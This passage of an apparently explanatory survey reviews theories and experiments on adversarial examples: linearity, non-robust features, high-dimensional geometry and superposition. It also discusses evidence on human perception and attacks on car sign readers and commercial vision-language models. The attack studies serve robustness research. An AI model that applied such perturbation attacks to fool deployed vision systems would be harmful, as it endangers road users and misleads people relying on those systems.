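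Tanay and Griffin propose that training can tilt the boundary between two classes so that it lies very close to the data. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The boundary can tilt in a direction where the training images barely vary without misclassifying any of them, and a small change to an image in that direction then moves it across the boundary. This explanation doesn't require non-linearity, but it makes vulnerability depend on the data and the training instead of on the number of pixels.

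### Six findings to account for

Gorton and Lewis list six findings that a theory of adversarial examples should explain. They made the list to argue for their own theory, but most of the findings come from other groups, and rival theories have to explain them too.

1. Adversarial examples exist for practically every network that anyone has tested, from the small digit classifiers of 2013 to large commercial models in 2026.
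2. The changes usually look like noise. This is less true of changes that have to work on many networks or from many angles. Elsayed and colleagues point to an altered picture of a cat, which a network labelled "computer" from several viewpoints and which had acquired visibly computer-like features.
3. Attacks transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one small network, and a second network with smaller layers misread 20 percent of them. Random noise of a larger size caused the second network no errors.
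4. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, takes a lot of computing power and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. There are exceptions: in Goodfellow and colleagues' first trial on MNIST, it reduced the ordinary error rate slightly, from 0.94 to 0.84 percent.
5. Networks that have had adversarial training are easier to interpret, with more neurons that match something a person would recognise.
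6. Networks can learn to classify ordinary images correctly from attacked images that carry the wrong labels.

The linearity argument explains the first finding and gives a possible explanation of the third. It also gives a reason to expect the fourth, since Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. It does much less to explain why the changes look like noise, because the changes for the linear classifiers that Tanay and Griffin examined had a readable pattern. It does not obviously explain the sixth finding.

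Boundary tilting may explain interpretability better. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt. The change to an image that most quickly alters the network's answer would then resemble the differences between real images, so it would look meaningful to a person.

An explanation must also cover the harmlessness of random noise. A theory that made networks fragile in every direction would fit the first finding but wrongly imply that random noise is harmful. A theorist who already knows the findings can shape an explanation to fit them, so matching the list is a weaker test than predicting the result of a new experiment.

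### How far people are immune

The definition requires that a person still see the original class, and for several years researchers mostly assumed that people would. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They calculated their changes on ten networks at once and gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the image away from the centre, as the human eye does. With a budget of 32/255, the changes were visible but too small to alter what the picture showed to someone with time to look. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the person then chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog".

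As a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount and texture of the noise the same. The flipped changes altered the answers of two separate test networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of images, while the upright ones succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright changes. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse on the attacked pictures than on the control pictures.

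In another version, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the attacker's target more often than chance, so the changes did more than degrade the image.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255. They showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. In each of three experiments with nearly 400 people, participants favoured the version that networks also rated as more cat-like. The effect was small, about 4 to 6 percentage points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and it grew with the budget. The same study also gives reason for some caution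 about the earlier experiment, because the larger changes may have partly worked by hiding useful detail. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs at the budget of 32/255, they still made slightly more errors on attacked pictures than on control pictures (13.5 percent against 8.9).

These results show that people can detect some of the signal in an adversarial change, which is very different from being fooled by it. Someone who says that one photograph of a vase looks slightly more cat-like than another still knows that both show a vase, whereas the network classifies the first as a cat.

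Agreement between people and networks also depends a good deal on the experiment's design. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often guess which label a machine had given to an adversarial image. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied widely across people and images. They attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and it fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues' design is less open to this criticism, because both pictures in a pair came from the same photograph and the changes were subtle.

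*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) more strongly challenges the idea that people are immune to adversarial examples. Small image changes calculated on networks trained for robustness disrupted people's original categorization about 90 percent of the time and shifted it to a category the experimenters had chosen about 60 percent of the time. Changes calculated on ordinary networks had no such effect. Small changes to an image can apparently lead people, too, to put it in a different class, but ordinary networks are poor guides to which changes will do so.

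This matters for the definition because a change can then be small by the mathematical measure and still alter the true class. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) uses line drawings as an example. A few faint lines change a photograph only slightly, but people can see what they depict. The paper concludes that a vision system that matched human sight should respond to some small changes. A robust accuracy of 100 percent would then be the wrong target for a large perturbation budget. At a budget of 3/255, this matters little in practice because people can hardly see the changes.

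More recently, researchers have tried to bring networks closer to human vision. In the 2026 study of spatial frequency, networks were trained to match recordings of human brain activity while they learned to classify images. Networks that matched later stages of the brain's object-recognition pathway were more robust than those that matched earlier stages. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that a network that resists attacks does not necessarily sort images as people do.

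### Road signs and commercial cars

An attacker in a laboratory can set every pixel value exactly, but on the road the changes have to survive printing, distance, changing light and the car's own camera. Stickers on road signs showed early on that this was possible. RP2, a sticker attack from 2018, had a reported success rate of 63.5 percent against a research model, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, got 60.5 percent when they reproduced it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, the sign reader built into a car.

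In 2025, Wang and colleagues presented a much wider test of the published attacks at a security conference. They used four car models from leading brands, which they estimate represent at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars, using attacks designed on publicly available AI models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

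The attacks' successes were as hard to foresee as their failures. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, including one for which the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 percent. Results on research models were therefore a poor guide to which products would fail.

Part of the explanation lies outside the neural network. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it will hide the sign throughout only 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). Memory helps an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. With a 10 percent chance at each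 of the 20 moments, a false sign would appear 88 percent of the time. Successive camera frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, some published hiding attacks that had succeeded roughly 50 to 90 percent of the time succeeded at most 6.6 percent of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

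So the cars' resistance to these attacks is only weak evidence that their networks recognize signs correctly. The attacks were also designed on other models, and someone with access to a particular car's software might design more effective ones.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that small changes to an image can fool one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, even though such models have learned from far more varied data than a sign classifier. The attack tries to make a model respond as if it had seen a different picture. It succeeded on 64 percent of images when the model answered without reasoning and on 70 percent when it reasoned at length first. The researchers had no access to the model's weights, so the attack depended entirely on transfer.

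A gap of six percentage points is modest and may not hold for another set of images, but there was no sign that extra reasoning protected the model. In one case, GPT-5.5 resisted the altered image when it answered directly but gave the attacker's answer after high-effort reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning starts from an internal description of the image that the attack has already corrupted, though the success rates alone cannot confirm this.

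*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes cases in which one altered image misled models from three companies. The researchers queried versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary web interfaces. All of them described a panda as a dog and a picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that the same image can fool several commercial products, but not how often this happens.

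These success rates are much higher than those for road signs, at least partly because the attacker controls the digital file itself and the model receives only one image, with no stored detection from an earlier one. The rates were also measured on particular versions of the models and may not hold for later versions.

Smaller models with public weights differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that an attack aimed at a specific wrong answer succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B with the larger budgets, but only about 2 percent of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at any budget. The study treats Phi-3.5-Vision as an outlier whose design might be worth investigating. Its design may make it more robust, or the attack may be poorly suited to it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model's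 resistance to attacks not adapted to it is very weak evidence of robustness, so distinguishing these possibilities would require an attack built specifically for Phi-3.5-Vision.

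## Explanations from training data and from geometry

The linearity argument does not explain why training produces networks that tiny changes to the input can fool. Later theories attribute this to the training images, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, or the amount of data.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples arise because the network has learned something true about its data. Earlier work had mostly treated them as a defect of the network. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class but that people can't see, and a network trained only for accuracy uses them along with visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can therefore change the network's answer by altering the faint patterns without changing the visible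 features.

Their definitions cover the case of two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if its value tends to agree with the class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over images. A feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

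E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature. The usual training loss rewards both kinds equally.

The theory claims that these fragile features help a network classify new, unaltered photographs. Without this claim, the theory would be almost circular, since any network that an attacker can fool must rely on something the attacker can alter. Ilyas and colleagues tested the claim with two kinds of training set.

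In one experiment, researchers took a network made robust by adversarial training and treated the activations in its last internal layer as the features it relied on. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's activations nearly matched those for the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Anything the robust network ignored came from the random starting image and was therefore unrelated to the label. A new network trained on these images, without adversarial training, had good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test images. When the researchers repeated the procedure using a standard network instead of the robust one, the newly trained network had good accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness to attacks. Fragility therefore depends partly on what the training images contain,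 not only on how the network learns.

The second construction removed the useful visible features instead. The researchers chose a wrong class for each image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. To a person, the photographs simply look mislabelled. The researchers chose the wrong class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

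| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes would give 10 percent accuracy. The fixed rule makes the test especially hard, because a network that had learned to call visible dogs "cat" would systematically mislabel the test photographs. The networks must have learned the "cat" pattern that the attack had added, and real cats must contain it too. The 63.3 percent figure shows how well networks can classify photographs from such patterns alone, but not how much an ordinary network depends on them when visible features are also available.

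The theory can explain transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs should find similar faint patterns. It also implies that attacks will transfer best to the designs that learn those patterns most readily. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and a fixed-rule training set made with a ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The better a design learned from this set, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design. The prediction succeeded, but it does not identify the images on which attacks will transfer.

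In a 2019 discussion of the paper in the online journal Distill, Preetum Nakkiran presented adversarial examples designed not to transfer between networks. Networks could not learn to classify ordinary images from them. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network and carry no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes, but they say the result supports their theory, which implies that a change without useful features should not transfer.

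Gabriel Goh raised a different worry, that the attack might add a little of the visible cat along with the invisible pattern. Goh estimated that this leak could account for only a small amount of accuracy in the random-label version. The leak can't explain the fixed-rule result, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the formal definition admits features that merely mix a robust signal with useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition is looser than they would like, but reply that networks could not have learned to classify real photographs from such features.

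*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that the features behind this sensitivity must be more than overfitting to one training set. That seems right for attacks that transfer, but Nakkiran's examples show that it doesn't hold for every attack. The exchange doesn't appear to settle how common each kind of attack is.

### Whether high dimensions make errors unavoidable

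Another group of theories concerns every possible classifier, however people build or train it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a theorem of this type. It measures changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and rests on three assumptions:

1. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so that images are points in a cube with n dimensions.
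2. The images of class c are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if they were spread evenly over the cube.
3. The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube and assigns at most half the volume to class c.

If these hold, a random image of class c is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

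The proof uses the fact that if a region fills half of a cube with many dimensions, nearly every point in the cube lies within a short distance of that region, whatever its shape. The points that the classifier does not label c fill at least half the cube, so only a tiny volume lies further than ε from all of them. The density limit U then restricts how many images of class c can fit into that volume.

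For images spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the theorem guarantees that at least 99.97 percent of them lie within a distance of 1 from an error. That is very close, since the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube is about 55. But natural images are far from evenly spread. If a class were confined to nine-tenths of the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values, a very mild restriction, U would already be above 10^140, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for distances below about 7. The common limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value permits a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7.

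Shafahi and colleagues recognise that photographs may lie on a thin surface inside the cube, which would make U infinite. They suggest thickening the surface with slight random noise, which makes U finite but can leave it enormous. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that such proofs rely on most points of a high-dimensional blob lying next to its edge, so they do not apply to natural images if those lie near the centre. Shafahi and colleagues also find their guarantee particularly weak for the maximum norm, which most attack studies use.

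The theory is better at explaining why some collections of images are harder to defend than others. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, giving each image 3,136 pixel values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Networks were still far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's photographs, which spreads them more widely through the cube and lowers U. They also prove that enlarging the digits does not change the limit on robustness relative to the size of the image, which agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the images, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

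In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) link adversarial vulnerability with ordinary mistakes. They trained networks to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

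"Adversarial Spheres" (2018) studies classifiers trained to tell apart two concentric spheres. It proves that a classifier's error rate on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, limits the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error. With 1 percent errors in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of roughly one in 600,000. The trained networks came close to the limit regardless of design, so on this data they had no particular weakness beyond making some errors.

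Gilmer and colleagues showed that their spheres result does not carry over to MNIST's images of digits. They constructed a set containing 1 percent of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. A classifier that erred only on that set would be quite robust. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was more fragile than its error rate required. Even on the spheres, the errors are avoidable in principle. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between data points gives a nearly perfect classifier from a modest amount of data, both with and without attacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges the spheres result unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

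### Human vision as a possible counterexample

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the images from a list of d random numbers, so that a small change to the numbers changes the image only slightly. If d is large and the function is smooth enough, then for any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the images, most images lie very close to one that the classifier labels differently. This theorem also applies to people, so either small changes can fool them too, or no smooth, high-dimensional generator describes natural images.

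The theorem does not rule out human robustness or much better networks. For a CIFAR-10 generator with d = 100, it implies that no classifier can withstand changes of 10 percent of an image's size for more than three-quarters of the images. For a quarter of the images, a change of 0.02 percent altered a standard network's answer, and a change of 0.2 percent, one-fiftieth of the limit, altered that of a network with adversarial training. For an image of medium brightness, a 10 percent change is a distance of about 2.8, which is more than the common budget permits, so people could resist every change within that budget without contradicting the theorem.

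Human vision therefore does not refute the theorems, but it is evidence against the idea that barely visible changes must fool every accurate classifier. This evidence is incomplete, because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain and people have been tested only with attacks designed on networks. Changes that researchers designed on robust networks shifted people's answers quite often.

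Fawzi and colleagues suggest that using a separate generator for each class might avoid the smoothness assumption. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) derives limits for that case too. But these limits describe generated images and apply to real photographs only to the extent that the generator imitates those photographs well.

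### The extra data that robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offer a less pessimistic explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They argue that a robust classifier may exist, but finding it takes more examples than finding an accurate one. According to Salvatore and colleagues' summary, when each class follows a bell-shaped distribution, the number of examples needed grows at least with the square root of the number of dimensions. This bound holds for any learning method.

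An invented example shows where the square root comes from. Each input has 10,000 numbers, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner takes one labelled example and uses its numbers as weights. The noise in the weights mostly cancels when the learner adds up 10,000 products, so it classifies more than 99.9 percent of new inputs correctly. An attacker who may change each number by 0.3 can match every change to the sign of the corresponding weight. The noise in the weights then adds to the attack's effect instead of cancelling, and accuracy falls to about 20 percent. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the standard deviation of the noise in its weights falls to 0.5, and the same attack hardly ever succeeds.

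The weights of the one-example learner are mostly noise, which doesn't hurt ordinary accuracy but can be exploited by an attacker. The noise can grow as fast as the fourth root of the number of dimensions without reducing ordinary accuracy. Averaging n examples divides the noise by only √n, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

The theory implies that more data should help, and some evidence supports this. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network design well suited to their spheres. The network had no adversarial examples when trained on 50 million points, but it did when trained on one million, even though its estimated error rate was then around one in 10^20. For real images, Salvatore and colleagues cite the success of adversarial training with additional, artificially generated pictures.

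A large amount of data is clearly not enough, though. Vision-language models have learned from enormous collections of images, and attacks still fool them. Gilmer and colleagues started one network from settings that made no errors, and ordinary training soon introduced adversarial examples because it lowered the average loss while raising the worst-case loss. Neither result contradicts the theorem, which sets a minimum amount of data but doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will use it well. Natural images also don't follow bell curves, so the square root is at best a rough guide to how much data a robust vision system would need.

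### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues locate the problem in the set of images that a network would confidently put in each class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

PM(c) = {x in the cube : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the softmax assigns to class c. The perceptual manifold for "cat" contains every image that the network is at least 90 percent sure is a cat, including patterns of static as well as photographs of cats. They argue that this set extends in nearly every direction and fills so much of the cube that any photograph of a dog or a lorry lies very close to it.

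To sample the set, they start from random static and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the network's confidence in the chosen class until it passes 90 percent. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along the principal directions in which they vary:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

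Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, but variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5 because most of the variation is in one direction.

The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ^(−d). The second neighbour is at least 10 percent further away than the first for about 15 percent of samples in 20 dimensions, and for practically none in 500. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

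For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. The photographs in a class scored about 10 and 20 on the same two measures. A standard ImageNet network reached more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

To show how dimension affects distance, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the manifold is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

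(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In each of the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness, the average squared distance between the point and the ellipsoid is 1/6. The second term measures how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other directions. Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the second term is zero and the squared distance is about 509. For d = 3,060, the squared distance is 2 + (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 13.

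Their paper, however, reports about 50 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Most of the gap arises because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere; a direct calculation with radii from 6 to 30 gives about 52. Squared distances of 509 and 50 still differ by a factor of ten, so the toy model supports the idea that high-dimensional sets are closer. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the maximum that the 8/255 budget allows, so dimension alone does not bring the ellipsoid close enough for an attack within that budget.

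The theory implies that more robust networks should have manifolds with fewer dimensions that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks and in a set of ImageNet networks. The manifolds of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had participation ratios of about 250, roughly 25 times the figure for photographs. Samples from most manifolds looked like static, but in a network with 71 percent robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dogs and horses were recognisable. Those manifolds had participation ratios of only 80 to 140.

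### What the dimension figures measure

This evidence is correlational. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its manifolds, so adversarial training could have lowered the dimension and raised robust accuracy without the first causing the second. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds and then attack them.

The high dimension also comes partly from the sampling method. A million samples of pure random static, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If static needs only a tiny adjustment before a standard network confidently labels it "cat", the adjusted samples are still almost pure static and must have nearly the same ratio. The figure of 3,060 is therefore mainly evidence that confident errors lie close to random static in every direction, which is itself an important fact about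 the network. The link between dimension and distance is less impressive, however, because a search that ends sooner automatically keeps more of the dimension it started with.

The starting static can't explain everything, since all the networks began from the same kind of static and some ended at 250, so the measurements do respond to real differences between networks. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the distance measurements for the class "truck", starting from photographs instead of static. The new distances were slightly shorter and strongly correlated with those measured from static. This supports using static in place of photographs to measure distance, but not dimension.

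Another difficulty is that some of the drop in dimension may come from the 90 percent confidence threshold. Robust networks typically assign only 60 to 70 percent confidence to the CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95 percent or more. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore outside a robust network's own "cat" manifold.

The human and machine figures also describe different kinds of set. The machine's set covers everything the network would accept as a cat, while the human figure comes from a collection of photographs. People would also accept those photographs with faint noise on every pixel. Adding these noisy versions would make the human set extend in all 3,072 directions but would hardly change its participation ratio.

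Salvatore and colleagues go further and argue that networks cannot become robust without low-dimensional manifolds. This isn't strictly true, because a classifier could in principle correctly label photographs and everything within the perturbation budget around them, and label all the remaining static "cat". Its "cat" manifold would fill nearly the whole cube, yet no permitted attack on a photograph would succeed. Real networks may well be unable to learn this, so low dimension could still be necessary in practice.

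### Which theories conflict

The two explanations conflict most clearly over accuracy. A network trained on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. If networks gain accuracy from fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then giving up those features should often cause more ordinary errors. The CIFAR-10 networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested fit Ilyas and colleagues' account. Adversarial training made one design about ten times as robust, while its error rate rose from 3.9 to 16.0 percent. The spheres theorem remains true, but it doesn't appear to describe these networks.

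The strong form of the inevitability claim, that barely visible changes must fool any accurate classifier, also conflicts with the other theories, which hold that different data or training could improve robustness. The theorems themselves are compatible with those theories. They set an upper limit on robustness, and present networks are so far below it that something else must explain most of their fragility.

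The need for extra data is consistent with the non-robust features explanation. Fragile patterns may be easy to learn from the available photographs, while learning a classifier that doesn't rely on them takes many more examples.

Salvatore and colleagues present their theory as a rival to the non-robust features account because robust networks compress the whole manifold rather than only ignoring particular features. The two accounts may still describe the same fact at different levels. A network that responds to a faint "cat" pattern wherever it occurs will also respond to it in static, and nearly any static can carry the pattern. The network's "cat" manifold, the set of images it perceives as cats, will therefore be huge. On this reading, the manifold is huge because the network responds to non-robust features.

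An experiment could test this by measuring the dimension of the manifolds in networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' first training set, which produces fairly robust networks without adversarial training because it leaves out the fragile features. If the manifolds are low-dimensional, removing those features was enough to lower their dimension. If they are still high-dimensional, the theories concern different things, and high dimension is not the obstacle to robustness that Salvatore and colleagues take it to be.

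## Explanations from overlapping features inside the network

The theories described so far don't explain what happens in the layers between the pixels and the answer. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have proposed that the weakness arises in these layers. A network represents more properties of an image than a layer has neurons, so the properties share neurons. An attacker may therefore be able to trigger one property by slightly changing many others.

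### How features come to overlap

The activations of a layer with 512 neurons are a list of 512 numbers, which is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Researchers often model a feature, such as fur or a curved edge, as a direction in this space. If feature i has the direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the activations are

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

At most 512 directions in this space can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be almost at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

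In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition, when each feature is absent from most inputs. They trained a network to pass five features through a layer with two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was present in every input, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

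The cost is interference. To read the strength of feature j, a later layer multiplies the activations by the matching numbers in vⱼ and adds up the products. If every direction has length 1, the result is

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The term vᵢ · vⱼ is the overlap between two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Everything after aⱼ is false signal from other features. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so the false signal is usually small, and a neuron that responds only above a threshold can filter it out.

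Suppose that 100 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, and that the neuron doesn't respond to readings below 0.1. Nudging one of those features by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the reading, which has no effect. Nudging all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5, so the neuron responds as if the target feature were present. If the nudges had random signs, they would typically change the reading by only about 0.05, which is too little to make the neuron respond.

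The arithmetic is the same as in the linearity argument, with overlaps between features in place of pixel weights. Superposition also offers a reason why a network would respond to irrelevant features, which is that it has too few dimensions to keep all the overlaps at zero.

How much overlap helps an attacker depends on how the attack is limited. Suppose the target feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. If the attacker may change every feature by 0.1, including the target, the target's reading rises by 0.6 instead of the 0.1 possible without overlap. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, overlap increases the largest possible rise by only about 12 percent, because √(1 + 100 × 0.05²) is 1.12. More generally, when k directions are spread as evenly as possible through m dimensions, overlap multiplies the worst effect of a change of fixed length by √(k/m).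 For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2.

An attacker changes pixels rather than features, so these figures do not translate directly into a perturbation budget. Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage builds up across layers, because false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attack can exploit overlaps again.

### Changing the overlap in toy networks

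Elhage and colleagues found early evidence of a link between superposition and adversarial examples. As superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks up to a tenth of the size of the average input, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy results in general that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

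Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with networks that pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The column's length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if the network drops it, so the sum of the squared lengths approximately counts the stored features. Dividing this sum by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

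They could not set this number directly, so they varied how rare the features were, training 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in 10 to 100 percent of inputs. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. For attacks built with Elhage and colleagues' method, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

With a more standard attack, vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, plausibly because activating a feature pushes the reading of its opposite below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. The amount of superposition therefore matters less than which features overlap and in which direction.

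Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the networks. Gorton and Lewis expect this change to hide the effect rather than create it, because when fewer features are active, fewer output neurons are above zero and open to attack.

Gorton and Lewis then worked in the opposite direction, training networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same rarity, these networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest, which is further evidence that the arrangement matters. This experiment is weaker evidence that superposition causes vulnerability, because adversarial training could reduce both separately.

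### Calculating the best attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and calculated what the attacks should look like. They invented a task in which each input contains a few numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. After every attack, they could add up the numbers again to check whether the altered input still belonged to its original class, which no formula can establish for a photograph.

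Their network first compresses the input x into a smaller number of dimensions, h = Wₑx, and then computes the score of class c as w_c · h. A change δ to the input shifts the gap between a target class t and the original class s by (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ. For a change of fixed Euclidean length, this shift is largest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the evidence for each class enters the compressed layer along roughly the direction the network uses to read that class's score. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for every class, including classes not involved in the confusion, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s.

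In a small example, a network represents three classes in two dimensions, and the first two have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the third lies halfway between them, at (1, 1)/√2, evidence for class 3 adds equally to the scores of classes 1 and 2, so an attacker who wants the network to misclassify class 1 as class 2 gains nothing by changing that evidence. If the third direction is (1, −1)/√2 instead, evidence for class 3 raises the score of class 1 and lowers the score of class 2. The best attack then also reduces the evidence for class 3, and a change of the same length shifts the gap between the two scores 41 percent further. Both networks fit three classes into two dimensions, but the second is easier to attack because of how it arranges them.

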